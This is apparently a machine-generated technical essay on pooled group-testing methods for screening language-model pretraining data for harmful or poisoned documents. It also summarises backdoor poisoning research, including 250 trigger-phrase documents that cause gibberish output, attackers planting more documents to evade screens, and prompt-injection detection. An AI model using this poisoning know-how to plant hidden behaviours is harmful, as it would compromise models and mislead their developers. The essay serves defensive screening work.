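# Pooled screening of training documents with an imperfect classifier

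## Group testing and the screening of training data

Group testing is a method for finding rare items in a large collection without testing each one separately. The tester pools several items, runs one test on the pool, and tests the items individually only if the result is positive. Dorfman (1943) proposed it in *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations* for the blood tests used to screen United States army conscripts for syphilis. Laboratories have since used it for other diseases, including Covid-19, and engineers have used it to find faults in computer networks.

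Group testing might also work for text. Companies that train language models run classifiers (programs that sort documents into wanted and unwanted) over their training data. If unwanted documents are rare, running the classifier once on several documents combined might clear them all.

### What developers look for

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, which uses text that developers gather largely from the web. The datasets contain at least hundreds of millions of documents (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, *Deep Ignorance*, 2025), far more than any staff could read.

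Some of those documents are harmful, meaning the developer wants to keep their content out of training, whether or not anyone planted it. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic used a classifier to find and remove harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, measured relative to the score that random guessing would give. Other developers filter for more ordinary reasons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal information, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work.

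The main reason to screen documents before training, rather than teach the finished model to refuse, is that the effect seems to last longer. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out biology material that could serve as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. Their models then withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on such material, over ten times more than models with safeguards added after training. The filtered models could still use the information when someone put it in the prompt. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) similarly argues that filtering is safer as long as safeguards added after training remain weak.

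Other documents are poisoned, meaning that somebody planted them to give the trained model a behaviour its developer does not want, such as a bias towards one company's products or a hidden response to a particular phrase. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, showed that text outsiders add to public web pages can pass through the usual quality filters and end up in a training corpus. They also cite earlier work in which a small number of poisoned documents was enough to poison a model, regardless of the size of the model or the dataset. Developers cannot rely on later training to remove planted behaviours. In the experiments of *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), these behaviours survived the usual later stages, even though those stages used clean data.

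O'Brien and colleagues screened each document individually, in two stages. A keyword search checked every document, and about 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few suspicious terms to need further review. The team then used a small classifier, trained on labelled examples, to review the documents that the search had flagged. This second stage used an estimated 0.83% of the computation that went into training the model.

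Pooling saves little computation when the classifier is small. The number of runs matters more when a developer wants to screen with a more capable model, such as a large language model that can identify a document's purpose. By the usual rule of thumb, running a model over a corpus once takes about a third of the computation needed to train a model of the same size on it, and few developers would want to add that much. Developers have more reason to use a capable model when screening for poisoned documents, because a keyword list is of little use if they don't know what the attacker planted.

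### Pools, checks and errors

A document is positive if it is poisoned or harmful, whatever label the classifier gives it. The prevalence, p, is the share of positive documents in the corpus. A check is one run of the classifier on either a single document or a pool of g documents submitted together. A perfect check on a pool would come out positive if the pool contained at least one positive document, and negative otherwise.

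Real checks make two kinds of error. Sensitivity (Se) is the probability that a check comes out positive when a positive document is present, so a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.9 misses one positive in ten. Specificity (Sp) is the probability that a check comes out negative when no positive document is present. Even with a specificity of 0.99, most flagged documents can be clean when positives are rare. If a classifier with this specificity and a sensitivity of 0.9 checks a million documents one by one, and 1,000 of them are positive, it flags 900 of the positives and 9,990 clean documents.

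Testing is adaptive when the tester chooses later pools based on earlier results. The tester can instead fix every pool in advance, which allows all the checks to run in parallel. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2026) surveys both approaches, but mostly the second.

### Dorfman's two-stage scheme

Dorfman's scheme is adaptive but has only two rounds. In the first, the tester divides the items into pools of g and checks each pool once. A negative result clears every item in the pool. If the result is positive, the tester checks all g items one at a time in the second round. According to Aldridge and colleagues, this remained the most widely used pooling method for Covid-19, partly because the laboratory test was slow and people didn't want to wait for more than two rounds.

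Suppose for now that checks never err, and that each document is positive with probability p, independently of the others. The first round costs one check per pool, or 1/g per document. A pool of g documents is entirely clean with probability (1 − p)^g. Otherwise the second round costs g further checks, which is one for each document in the pool. The expected number of checks per document is therefore

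$$\frac{1}{g} + 1 - (1-p)^g$$

Checking every document individually counts as 1 on this scale, so the formula also gives the work required for pooling as a fraction of the work required for individual checks.

When gp is small, (1 − p)^g is close to 1 − gp, so the expression is close to 1/g + gp. As g grows, the first term falls and the second rises. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, at g = 1/√p, where it is about 2√p. Aldridge and colleagues give the corresponding worst-case result: with k positives among n items, pools of about √(n/k) items need at most 2√(nk) checks, even if every positive is in a different pool.

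At a prevalence of 0.1%, or one positive document in a thousand, 1/√p is 31.6, so g = 32 is a natural choice. For a million documents, the first round takes 31,250 checks. About 985 pools contain at least one positive, and checking the documents in those pools individually takes some 31,500 more. The total is just under 63,000 checks, or 0.063 per document, roughly 94% fewer than checking every document individually. The tester needs only a rough estimate of the prevalence, since pools of 16 or 64 would both take about 0.078 checks per document.

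The saving shrinks quickly as positives become more common. Dorfman tabulated the best pool sizes for prevalences from 1% to 30%. The table below shows some of his values, plus a first row calculated from the same formula.

| Prevalence | Best pool size | Checks per document |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 32 | 0.063 |
| 1% | 11 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 5 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 4 | 0.59 |
| 20% | 3 | 0.82 |
| 30% | 3 | 0.99 |

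These figures assume that the positives are spread randomly among the pools. If they cluster, and the tester can guess where, pooling is more efficient, because testing the members of one pool individually then finds several positives. The University of Cambridge pooled its students for Covid-19 tests by social bubble, with about eight to a pool. Documents from the same website might be roughly equivalent to a social bubble.

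### The argument for pooling documents

Dorfman attached two conditions to the scheme: the prevalence has to be low enough, and a test on a group has to be easier or cheaper than separate tests on its members. He relied on two more things without listing them as conditions. He set the possibility of error aside, and he remarked in a footnote that syphilis tests stay positive even when the sample is greatly diluted. For training documents, the full argument needs four premises:

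1. Positive documents are rare.
2. A check on a pool still comes out positive when only one of its documents is positive.
3. The classifier's errors on different checks are independent of one another.
4. A check on a pool costs about as much as a check on a single document.

If all four premises hold, a developer can find nearly the same documents as it would by screening each one individually, at a fraction of the cost. The formula above addresses rarity. The other three premises might not hold for text as they do for blood.

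The risk to the second premise is dilution, the fall in sensitivity as a positive document is mixed with more clean ones. Aldridge and colleagues mention that this can happen with blood too, where enough negative samples could bring the antigen below a detectable level. In Dorfman's scheme, the positives in a missed pool are lost because nobody retests a negative pool. Suppose sensitivity is 0.9 on single documents but only 0.6 on pools of 32. The first round would then discard about 400 of the 1,000 positives in the example, and even a perfect second round could not recover them.

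The obvious way to repair such errors is to check each document again, perhaps in a different pool, but how well this works depends on whether the errors are independent. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and independent errors, two checks both miss the same positive only 1% of the time. But if the classifier misses a document because of something in the document itself, such as an unusual language or a disguised meaning, it will probably miss it again, and the miss rate stays near 10%. Poisoned documents seem especially prone to this, since whoever writes them has a reason to write text that classifiers miss.

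A laboratory runs one analysis on a pooled blood sample, however many people contributed to it, but a language model that reads 32 documents placed end to end has about 32 times as much text to process. If the price of a check rises in proportion to length, the first round alone costs as much as checking every document singly, and the whole scheme costs about 3% more, despite using 94% fewer checks. Pooling might still save money if each call to the model carries a large fixed charge. Qu, Madden and Li found a surprisingly high fixed overhead in *Low-Latency Semantic Processing with Optimal Prompt-Level Batching*, though they measured it in waiting time. Merging the documents inside the classifier might also help, because part of the processing would then happen only once per pool.

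### How far anyone has tried it

No published experiment seems to have pooled separate text documents, run a classifier on each pool, and followed up only the positive pools. The evidence on whether this would work is therefore indirect.

Liang and Zou (2020) ran the experiment closest in method. In *Neural Group Testing to Accelerate Deep Learning*, they merged images inside a neural network to find rare inappropriate ones, and named text as a direction for future work. *Efficient Neural Network based Classification and Outlier Detection for Image Moderation* (2023) also used images. The survey by Aldridge and colleagues, revised in May 2026, lists image pooling among the uses of group testing in machine learning but has no entry for screening text. They say that their list is far from complete, so the omission is only weak evidence that no such work exists.

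Several studies of text use methods that are close to group testing but not quite the same. *PromptLocate* (2025) addresses prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model will read. It cuts the material into segments, runs a detector on groups of them, and uses binary search to find the contaminated ones. This is similar to Dorfman's idea, but all the segments come from one input. They are also grouped for a different reason, which is that an attacker's instruction can spread over several segments, and one segment alone may not contain enough of it for the detector to flag.

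Xu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *RevMUX*, merge several texts into one input, process them in a single pass, and recover a separate result for each. In batch prompting, the user puts several texts in one prompt and asks the model to label each one. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* reports a test of this with eight models and up to 1,000 items per prompt. Both techniques spread the cost of a call over several texts, which is relevant to the fourth premise. Neither rules out a whole pool with a single negative answer, so neither depends on positives being rare. The evidence on dilution is also indirect. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) reports a test in which models picked out the harmful sentences in a long text, a related task that requires more than a yes or no.

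People who want to make fewer calls to a large model have used approaches other than pooling. *Falcon* (2026) covers filtering documents by a condition stated in ordinary language, and some of its test queries match fewer than 1% of the documents, a range where pooling should work well. Yet the rival methods in its comparison use a small model or a clustering step to classify the easy documents and send the uncertain ones to the large model.

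A direct test would not be hard to run. An experimenter would take a corpus with known positives and apply one classifier to each document individually, then to the same documents in pools of, say, 8 and 32. The experimenter would then compare the positives found, the number of checks and the amount of text processed.

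## How rare the documents are, and how many checks rarity could save

The share of positive documents depends mostly on what the developer is looking for. An attacker may plant a few hundred poisoned documents in a corpus of a billion, while documents on a harmful topic may make up 1% or more of it. These shares differ by a factor of tens of thousands, and pooling has a different limit in each case.

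### Poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents in the training data matters much more than their share. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control some fixed share. One earlier experiment used 0.1%, which would be about a million documents in a corpus of a billion. For the 2025 study, the team trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset. Each contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred tokens of gibberish. The aim was a model that writes normally until the phrase appears and then produces gibberish.

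The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter models. In a corpus of a billion documents, 250 would be a prevalence of 0.000025%, or one in four million.

This result covers only fairly simple attacks. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and when they poisoned the fine-tuning of a chat model to make it comply with harmful requests. But they didn't test whether behaviour planted in pretraining survives realistic safety training. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

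A screen that caught 60% of the 250 documents would probably have stopped this attack, since 100 documents weren't enough. An attacker who expected a screen might plant 2,500, and a screen with a sensitivity of 0.9 would then miss 250. Even 2,500 is only one document in 400,000 before screening. At the high end, Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone manipulating Wikipedia could poison about 0.27% of a common pretraining dataset. Dorfman's scheme would still save about 90% of the checks at that rate, so poisoned documents seem rare enough for pooling.

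### The fewest checks that could work

How few checks could find 250 documents among a billion? Suppose that checks never err. Each check has two possible results, so T checks can produce at most 2^T different sequences of results. To identify the positives with certainty, the tester needs a different sequence for every possible set of positives. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose k positives from n documents, which means that

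$$T \geq \log_2 \binom{n}{k}$$

Aldridge and colleagues call this the counting bound. It applies to both adaptive and non-adaptive schemes, and accepting a small risk of failure barely lowers it. With T checks, the probability of success is at most $2^T / \binom{n}{k}$, so each check below the bound halves that maximum.

For 250 poisoned documents among a billion, the bound is about 5,840 checks, or 23 per poisoned document. Checking every document individually takes 170,000 times as many. Doubling the corpus would add only 250 checks to the bound.

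A tester can get close to the bound only if nearly every check yields a full bit of information, which a yes-or-no answer provides when both answers are equally likely. A pool of g documents is clean with probability (1 − p)^g, which is one half when g is about 0.69/p. At a prevalence of one in four million, the ideal pool therefore holds about 2.8 million documents. If a document averages 1,000 tokens, that is 2.8 billion tokens, or about 1% of the training data for the largest models in the poisoning study. No text classifier can read that much at once. Dorfman's scheme needs far more checks, a million, and its best pool size would still be 2,000 documents.

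### What a limit on pool size does

Suppose instead that the classifier can handle 100 documents at a time. This may be optimistic, since sensitivity could fall well before pools get that large. Every document has to go into at least one pool, so the first round takes at least 10 million checks. More generally, n documents in pools of at most g need at least n/g checks, so pooling can't reduce the number of checks by more than a factor of g, however rare the positives are.

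In this example the first round accounts for almost all the checks. At most 250 pools contain a poisoned document, so checking all their members individually adds no more than 25,000 checks, or 0.25%, to the first round's 10 million. Splitting the positive pools repeatedly would reduce those 25,000 to roughly 2,000, which hardly changes the total. A developer who is looking only for poison, with pools of this size and an accurate classifier, has little reason to use anything more elaborate than Dorfman's scheme. Fixing all the pools in advance would probably be worse, because a lower bound that Aldridge and colleagues quote for that case gives roughly 14 million checks.

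The small pools are inefficient because their results are predictable. Only about one in 40,000 contains a poisoned document, so a check yields about 0.0004 bits of information on average. *Nearly Optimal Sparse Group Testing* (2017) shows more generally that even mild limits on pool size can make the required number of tests grow as a power of the number of items rather than with its logarithm. Here, doubling the corpus adds 250 checks to the counting bound but 10 million to the first round.

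*Small-Error Cascaded Group Testing* (2026) gives a formula for the penalty in a variant of group testing. Limiting pools to G items multiplies the number of tests in its scheme by

$$\frac{1}{1 - e^{-kG/n}}$$

where kG/n is the average number of positives in a full pool. With pools of 100, this factor is about 40,000 at a prevalence of one in four million, but only 1.6 at a prevalence of 1%. The exact factor needn't carry over to ordinary group testing, but the general point does: a limit on pool size is expensive when it is far below 1/p, and otherwise fairly harmless.

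False positives also limit the saving. If specificity (Sp) is 0.99 for pools as well as for single documents, about 100,000 of the 10 million pools test positive despite being clean. Checking their members individually takes another 10 million checks, which cuts the saving from a factor of 100 to a factor of 50. Larger pools wouldn't help, because the tester would still check about 1% of all documents individually. When positives are very rare, the saving from Dorfman's scheme can't exceed a factor of 1/(1 − Sp). Checking each positive pool a second time before checking its members would remove most of the false positives, but only if the errors are independent.

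Pooling reduces how many clean documents the developer wrongly flags. Aldridge and Ellis (2021), in *Pooled testing and its applications in the COVID-19 pandemic*, note that Dorfman's scheme typically produces many fewer false positives than individual testing, but slightly more missed cases. In the example, individual screening would flag 10 million clean documents. Dorfman's scheme would flag about 100,000, again assuming independent errors, because a clean document would need two false positives in a row to be flagged.

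### Harmful topics

Documents on harmful topics are more common, and their prevalence depends heavily on the definition. Working instructions for a weapon are presumably rare, but text about the underlying science is not. O'Brien and colleagues used a keyword search that sent about 8% of documents for review. Many of those were probably harmless, so 8% is better read as the prevalence under a very broad definition. A narrower definition might give about 1%.

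At a prevalence of 1%, Dorfman's scheme uses pools of 11 and takes 20% as many checks as individual screening. At 8%, it uses pools of 4 and takes 53% as many. A language model can easily read that much text, so pool size is no longer the obstacle. The counting bound is. When each document is positive independently with probability p, the bound per document is

$$-p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

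This comes to 0.081 checks per document at 1% and 0.40 at 8%. So with perfect checks, no scheme could reduce the number of checks by more than a factor of 12 at 1% or 2.5 at 8%.

*Revisiting nested group testing procedures* (2016) compares Dorfman's scheme with the best nested method, one that follows up a positive pool by checking part of it. The table gives the expected number of checks for a set of 100 items.

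| Prevalence | Dorfman's scheme | Best nested method | Counting bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 19.6 | 8.3 | 8.1 |
| 5% | 42.6 | 29.0 | 28.6 |
| 10% | 59.4 | 47.4 | 46.9 |
| 20% | 82.2 | 72.9 | 72.2 |
| 30% | 99.1 | 88.9 | 88.1 |

At a prevalence of 1%, a better way of following up positive pools cuts the number of checks by more than half and comes very close to the bound. The choice of method therefore matters much more for harmful topics than for poison. At 10%, even the best nested method saves only about half the checks.

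Above a prevalence of about 31%, Dorfman's scheme takes more checks than individual screening. Ungar proved in 1960 that above (3 − √5)/2, or about 38.2%, no scheme does better than checking items one by one (recounted in Malinovsky and Albert, 2014, *A note on the minimax solution for the two-stage group testing problem*). A pool of two shows roughly why. At 38.2%, a single document is clean with probability 0.618, and two documents are both clean with probability 0.618², or 0.382. The result of a check on the pair is then as unpredictable as the result of a check on one document, so both yield the same information. At higher prevalences, the pair is more predictably positive, so checking it yields less information than a check on one document.

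The prevalence of harmful documents in a whole corpus is unlikely to come near this threshold, but a quick filter raises the prevalence among the documents left to check. Suppose 1% of a corpus is harmful, and a keyword search flags 8% of the corpus, including all the harmful documents. The prevalence among flagged documents is then 12.5%, and at that level Dorfman's scheme saves only about a third of the checks.

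### When the developer misjudges the prevalence

The best pool size depends on the prevalence, which the developer may not know. For Dorfman's scheme, Malinovsky and Albert calculated how many more checks per item each pool size takes than the best size for the true prevalence. A pool size of 8 has the smallest worst-case excess. Averaging the excess over possible prevalences instead, using a standard starting assumption called the Jeffreys prior, gives a pool size of 13.

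At all the prevalences that Malinovsky and Albert list between 0.5% and 30%, pools of 8 take at most about 18% more checks than the best size, but at 0.01% they take 6.3 times as many. If one document in four million were poisoned, they would take about 12 times as many checks as pools of 100. The ratio can get this high because Malinovsky and Albert minimise the absolute number of extra checks per item, which is always small when pools of 8 already save most of the checks. A developer with a billion documents would also care about the ratio.

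Even a rough upper limit on the prevalence helps a lot. If the developer is confident that the prevalence is at most 0.5%, the same method gives pools of 30. Pools of this size take 0.3% more checks than the best size if the true prevalence is 0.1%, and 24% more if it is 0.5%.

Pools that are too large can eliminate the saving. Pools of 100 would take 0.64 checks per document at a prevalence of 1%, over three times the best figure for Dorfman's scheme. At 8% they would take 1.01, slightly more than individual screening. A developer could make this mistake by using one classifier to screen for both poisoned and harmful documents. If 1% of documents were harmful, they would make 63% of pools of 100 positive, and the rarity of the poison would no longer save any checks. It would be better to remove the harmful documents first, or to screen for poison separately.

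For harmful topics, the developer can measure the prevalence on a random sample. If the prevalence is 1%, a sample of 10,000 documents will contain about 100 positives, enough to estimate the prevalence to within about 20% of its true value. Somebody would have to read the flagged documents, though, because a classifier with a specificity of 0.99 would also flag about 99 false positives.

Sampling doesn't work for estimating how common poisoned documents are, because at a prevalence of one in four million, the developer would need to draw about 12 million documents for a 95% chance of including even one. Aldridge and colleagues describe ways to estimate the number of positives from pooled tests, but several require finding the pool size at which half the tests are positive, which here is 2.8 million documents. The developer doesn't need the exact number to choose a pool size, though. If pools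 can hold at most 100 documents, 100 is the best size for Dorfman's scheme at any prevalence below about one in 10,000, whether the attacker planted 250 or 25,000 documents in a billion.

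## Hwang's splitting method and the effect of a wrong answer

At a prevalence of 1%, the best nested method takes less than half as many checks as Dorfman's scheme. When a pool is positive, the tester checks half of it, works out which half contains a positive, and repeats this until one document is left, rather than checking every document in the pool. When every answer is right, this splitting needs almost as few checks as any method could. But each answer determines what the tester checks next, so one mistake can misdirect the rest of the search.

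### The method

Each check in the splitting method halves the number of documents left to search, whether the result is positive or negative. If a pool contains a positive document and its first half tests negative, the positive must be in the second half, so the tester can split that half without checking it first. Finding one positive in a pool of g documents therefore takes about log₂ g further checks.

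The simplest version starts each search with every document that remains. The first checks then tell the tester very little. If three of 1,000 documents are positive, a pool of all 1,000 is certain to test positive, and a pool of 500 does so 87.5% of the time. Frank Hwang's generalized method, published in 1972, starts with smaller pools. It requires an assumed maximum number of positives, d, and has four steps:

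1. If the number of remaining documents, n, is at most 2d − 2, check them one by one and stop.
2. Otherwise, check a pool whose size is the largest power of two that does not exceed (n − d + 1)/d. This is a little below n/d.
3. If the result is negative, discard the whole pool as clean and return to step 1 with the same d.
4. If the result is positive, keep halving until you find one positive document. Remove that document, discard every part that tested negative along the way, lower d by one, and return to step 1. All other documents in the pool go back with the rest.

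A pool whose size is a power of two can be halved evenly until one document remains. If there are d positives, a pool of about n/d documents contains about one on average, so checking it yields close to one bit of information.

Aldridge and colleagues give the number of checks for k positives among n items as

$$k \log_2 \frac{n}{k} + O(k)$$

where O(k) stands for a quantity no larger than some constant times k. The counting bound has the same leading term, so the method exceeds the bound by at most a fixed number of checks per positive. Allemann later reduced the excess to 0.255k plus lower-order terms.

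### An example with 1,000 documents

For n = 1,000 and d = 3, (n − d + 1)/d is 332.7. The largest power of two below that is 256, so the first pool has 256 documents. This is over the limit of 100 assumed earlier, but we assume for now that the classifier can handle it. If exactly three documents are positive, the first pool tests positive 59% of the time.

Suppose the positives are documents 77, 500 and 900. The first search goes as follows.

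| Check | Documents in the pool | Result | A positive must be among |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–256 | positive | 1–256 |
| 2 | 1–128 | positive | 1–128 |
| 3 | 1–64 | negative | 65–128 |
| 4 | 65–96 | positive | 65–96 |
| 5 | 65–80 | positive | 65–80 |
| 6 | 65–72 | negative | 73–80 |
| 7 | 73–76 | negative | 77–80 |
| 8 | 77–78 | positive | 77–78 |
| 9 | 77 | positive | 77 |

These nine checks find document 77 and clear documents 1 to 76. Document 77 alone accounts for all the positive results, so the tester has learned nothing about documents 78 to 256 and returns them to the documents still to be screened.

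That leaves 923 documents and at most two positives, so the next pool again has 256 documents, and it tests negative. The pool after that contains document 500, which takes nine checks to find. With 500 documents left and d = 1, pools of 256 and 128 test negative, a pool of 64 tests positive, and six more checks lead to document 900. The total is 28 checks, compared with about 110 for Dorfman's scheme using pools of 18.

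The last search ends with a negative result on document 899, so the tester identifies document 900 as positive by elimination, without checking it alone. The tester also clears documents 949 to 1,000 without putting them in any pool, because d = 3 and the tester has already found three positives. A fourth positive among them would go unnoticed. One more check on all the remaining documents would test the assumption that d = 3.

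If the first pool tests negative, one check has cleared 256 documents, and 744 remain. Since d is still 3, the next pool has 128 documents. If the later pools are negative too, the tester checks two more pools of 128, then three of 64, and so on down to single documents. When all 1,000 documents are clean, the method takes 26 checks to show it, while a single check on the whole set would have been enough. The method therefore suits a developer who expects about d positives better than one who expects none.

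In the worst case, Hwang's method takes 29 checks for this problem. The counting bound is 27.3, so no method could guarantee success with fewer than 28. Choosing a cautious d of 10 raises the worst case for Hwang's method to 84 checks.

### What a wrong answer does

If the check on the first pool misses document 77, the tester discards all 256 documents and never checks them again. In Dorfman's scheme, the tester would discard only 18 after a false negative.

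A false negative during the halving search can make the tester miss a positive document and flag a clean one. Suppose documents 129 to 256 are all clean, but the check on documents 1 to 128 wrongly comes out negative. The tester discards the first half and searches the second. If the remaining checks are correct, they all come out negative, and the tester declares document 256 positive by elimination.

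A false positive on a clean pool makes the tester search for a positive document that isn't there. The search takes eight more checks. If their answers are right, they are all negative, and the search ends at the last document in the pool. A search that ends in a long run of negatives is therefore suspicious, since only one real positive in 256 would be in the last position and produce the same run. The false find also lowers d, so if all three positives are in other pools, the tester will stop after finding two of them.

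Cuturi, Teboul and colleagues (2020), in *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing using Bayesian Sequential Experimental Design*, note that errors can produce contradictory results, which cause trouble for methods built on strict elimination. Hwang's method leaves many of these contradictions undetected. A pool might test positive although both halves would test negative, but once the first half tests negative, the tester never checks the second.

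Finding document 77 takes nine right answers in a row. If each answer is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the probability is 0.9⁹, or 0.39. The probability that all 28 answers are right is only 0.05. Smaller pools help a little. At a prevalence of 1%, with n = 1,000 and d = 10, the first pool has 64 documents, and the probability of seven right answers in a row is 0.48.

A failed search doesn't always lose the positive document. If a clean half falsely tests positive, the other half, which contains the document, goes back to the remaining documents. When a pool of 256 has a single positive at a random position, the tester finds it 39% of the time and wrongly discards it 36% of the time. In the other 25% of cases, it goes back to the remaining documents, and the tester may find it later.

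Dorfman's scheme needs only two right answers to find a document, so it succeeds 81% of the time at this error rate. However, about five of the clean pools test positive, which raises the total from 110 checks to about 200, and the tester wrongly flags about 14 clean documents. Splitting can therefore use some extra checks and still keep its advantage over Dorfman's scheme.

### Repeating each check

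The simplest repair is to check each pool several times and go with the majority. Teo and Scarlett (2021), in *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing via Noisy Binary Search*, give a standard bound on how many repetitions this takes. If each check errs independently with probability ρ, the majority is wrong with probability at most δ after

$$\frac{\ln (1/\delta)}{\tfrac{1}{2} \ln \frac{1}{4\rho(1-\rho)}}$$

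checks. Reliability improves quickly, because each additional check multiplies the bound on the error by the same factor. In their experiments, Teo and Scarlett also stopped as soon as the majority was settled. If the first three of five checks agree, the last two can't change the outcome.

The table shows how this affects the example when each check is right 90% of the time. The last column is the average number of checks needed to get 28 answers with early stopping.

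| Most checks per answer | Chance that an answer is wrong | Chance that 9 answers are all right | Chance that 28 answers are all right | Checks for 28 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 39% | 5% | 28 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 77% | 45% | 61 |
| 5 | 0.86% | 93% | 79% | 93 |
| 7 | 0.27% | 98% | 93% | 124 |

With up to seven checks per answer, splitting is far more reliable than Dorfman's scheme with single checks and still takes fewer checks.

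The tester can save more by repeating only the checks whose errors matter most. Suppose sensitivity is 0.9 and specificity is 0.99, so most errors are false negatives. The tester could check each negative pool a second time and discard it only if both results are negative. This raises sensitivity to 0.99 and lowers specificity to 0.98. In the example, half of the 28 answers are negative, so the rule adds about 15 checks. The chance of getting every answer right rises from 20% to 66%.

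### Confirming what the search finds

A fix that takes fewer checks is to run the search with little or no repetition, then check each document it finds individually several times. Confirming three documents with up to seven checks each takes at most 21 checks. These extra checks catch most false finds and stop them from lowering d, but they can't recover a document that the tester has already discarded.

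Teo and Scarlett deal with that by keeping everything that tests negative. One version of their method estimates the number of remaining positives and divides the documents at random into about that many pools. It searches each pool that seems to contain a positive, then checks whether the document it finds is positive. It removes only confirmed positives and puts all other documents, including those in pools that tested negative, into new random pools for the next pass. A later pass can then find a positive that an earlier test missed. Once few positives remain, the method switches to a simpler procedure with more repetition.

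The alternative would be to confirm every empty pool as thoroughly as every positive document, which Teo and Scarlett calculate would double the number of tests used for confirmation.

### Searches that can backtrack

Noisy binary search allows later answers to overturn earlier ones, whereas repetition settles each question before moving to the next. The tester arranges the pool in a fixed order and looks for the first positive document, weighting each position by how likely it is to hold that document. Each check covers the documents from the start of the order to the point where their weights add up to half of the total.

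Suppose checks are right 90% of the time, and a pool of documents 1 to 128 out of 256 tests positive. The tester multiplies the weights of documents 1 to 128 by 1.8 and those of documents 129 to 256 by 0.2, so the first half now has 90% of the weight. The next pool is documents 1 to 71 rather than 1 to 64, to allow for the chance that the first answer was wrong. If it was wrong, later correct answers will be negative, and each will multiply the weight of documents 129 to 256 by about 1.8. After three such answers, those documents have more than half of the weight, and the search has in effect backtracked.

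Burnashev and Zigangirov analysed a search of this kind in 1974. As Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, recount, it finds the right one of n positions with probability at least 1 − δ, using an expected number of checks of at most

$$\frac{\log_2 n + \log_2 \frac{1}{\delta} + \log_2 \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}{1 - H(\rho)}$$

Here H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ), and 1 − H(ρ) is the most information, in bits, that one unreliable answer can provide. This limit is 0.53 when ρ is 10%. For a pool of 256 already known to contain a positive, the formula gives 27 checks for a 90% chance of success. Halving with up to five checks per answer also takes about 27, and succeeds 93% of the time. Noisy binary search needs fewer checks only if the tester wants more certainty. For a 99% chance of success, the formula gives 34 checks, while halving with repeated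 checks takes about 44.

In 2007, Karp and Kleinberg studied a more general problem, in which some questions are harder to answer than others. They gave two algorithms, one that backtracks through a tree of possibilities and one that adjusts weights. In theory, both eventually need fewer checks than plain repetition, because repetition has to make each answer more reliable as the search gets longer. But Gretta and Price found that repetition beat both in experiments where each answer was right about 60% of the time. With 1,000 positions, the backtracking algorithm needed more than 2.9 million checks, while the other methods needed fewer than 6,000. Gretta and Price's own algorithm beat repetition only with more than about 1,000 positions. With a billion positions, repetition needed 2.3 times as many checks as their algorithm.

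Pools of text will rarely contain 1,000 documents, so plain repetition is probably good enough for screening. It also involves less reading, because the pools in a halving search shrink quickly, while those in a noisy binary search always start from the first document. If the positive is near the middle of a pool of 256, a noisy binary search with 27 checks would involve reading roughly 3,500 documents, counting repeats, compared with about 850 for halving with repetition.

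Teo and Scarlett had better results with Karp and Kleinberg's weight-adjusting algorithm, but they did not compare it with halving with repetition. They simulated 500 items with 10 positives and a 5% error rate, and used the algorithm inside a simple version of Hwang's method. This combination needed significantly fewer checks than the best methods that fix every pool in advance. When it made a mistake, it often got only one item wrong.

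### The limits of these repairs

No repair can eliminate all the extra checks that errors require. When a check provides at most 1 − H(ρ) bits, the minimum number of checks rises by a factor of 1/(1 − H(ρ)). An error rate of 1% adds 9% to the minimum, 5% adds 40%, and 10% adds 88%. At a prevalence of 1%, a 10% error rate raises the minimum from 0.081 checks per document to 0.15.

Scarlett (2018), in *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing*, proved a second limit, which applies to anyone who wants to identify every item correctly. With k positives, the number of checks must be at least about

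$$\frac{k \ln k}{\ln \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

Removing a positive from the collection changes the true answer only for pools where it is the only positive. If it appears in too few such pools, a few errors can hide it, and with many positives this will probably happen to at least one. When positives are a fixed share of the collection, the required number of checks grows faster than the collection, although checking each item once would be enough if there were no errors. A developer with a very large corpus should therefore accept a small share of mistakes.

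All these guarantees assume that the errors on different checks are independent. Repetition depends on this most obviously, because a deterministic classifier gives the same answer each time it reads the same pool, so a majority vote gains nothing unless the tester changes the pool. In *Noisy searching*, Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021) found that a 2008 proof about noisy binary search wrongly treated a selected group of answers as independent, although earlier answers had influenced which questions were in the group. Teo and Scarlett's guarantees rely on the 2008 result, but Dereniowski and his co-authors proved a bound of the same form.

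Teo and Scarlett also assume that false positives and false negatives are equally likely, which they acknowledge is not always realistic. Karp and Kleinberg's model is more flexible, but it requires that the chance of a positive result never falls as the pool grows, and dilution would violate this. A search designed for the lowest sensitivity across all pool sizes might still work, but it would need more checks.

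### Waiting for answers

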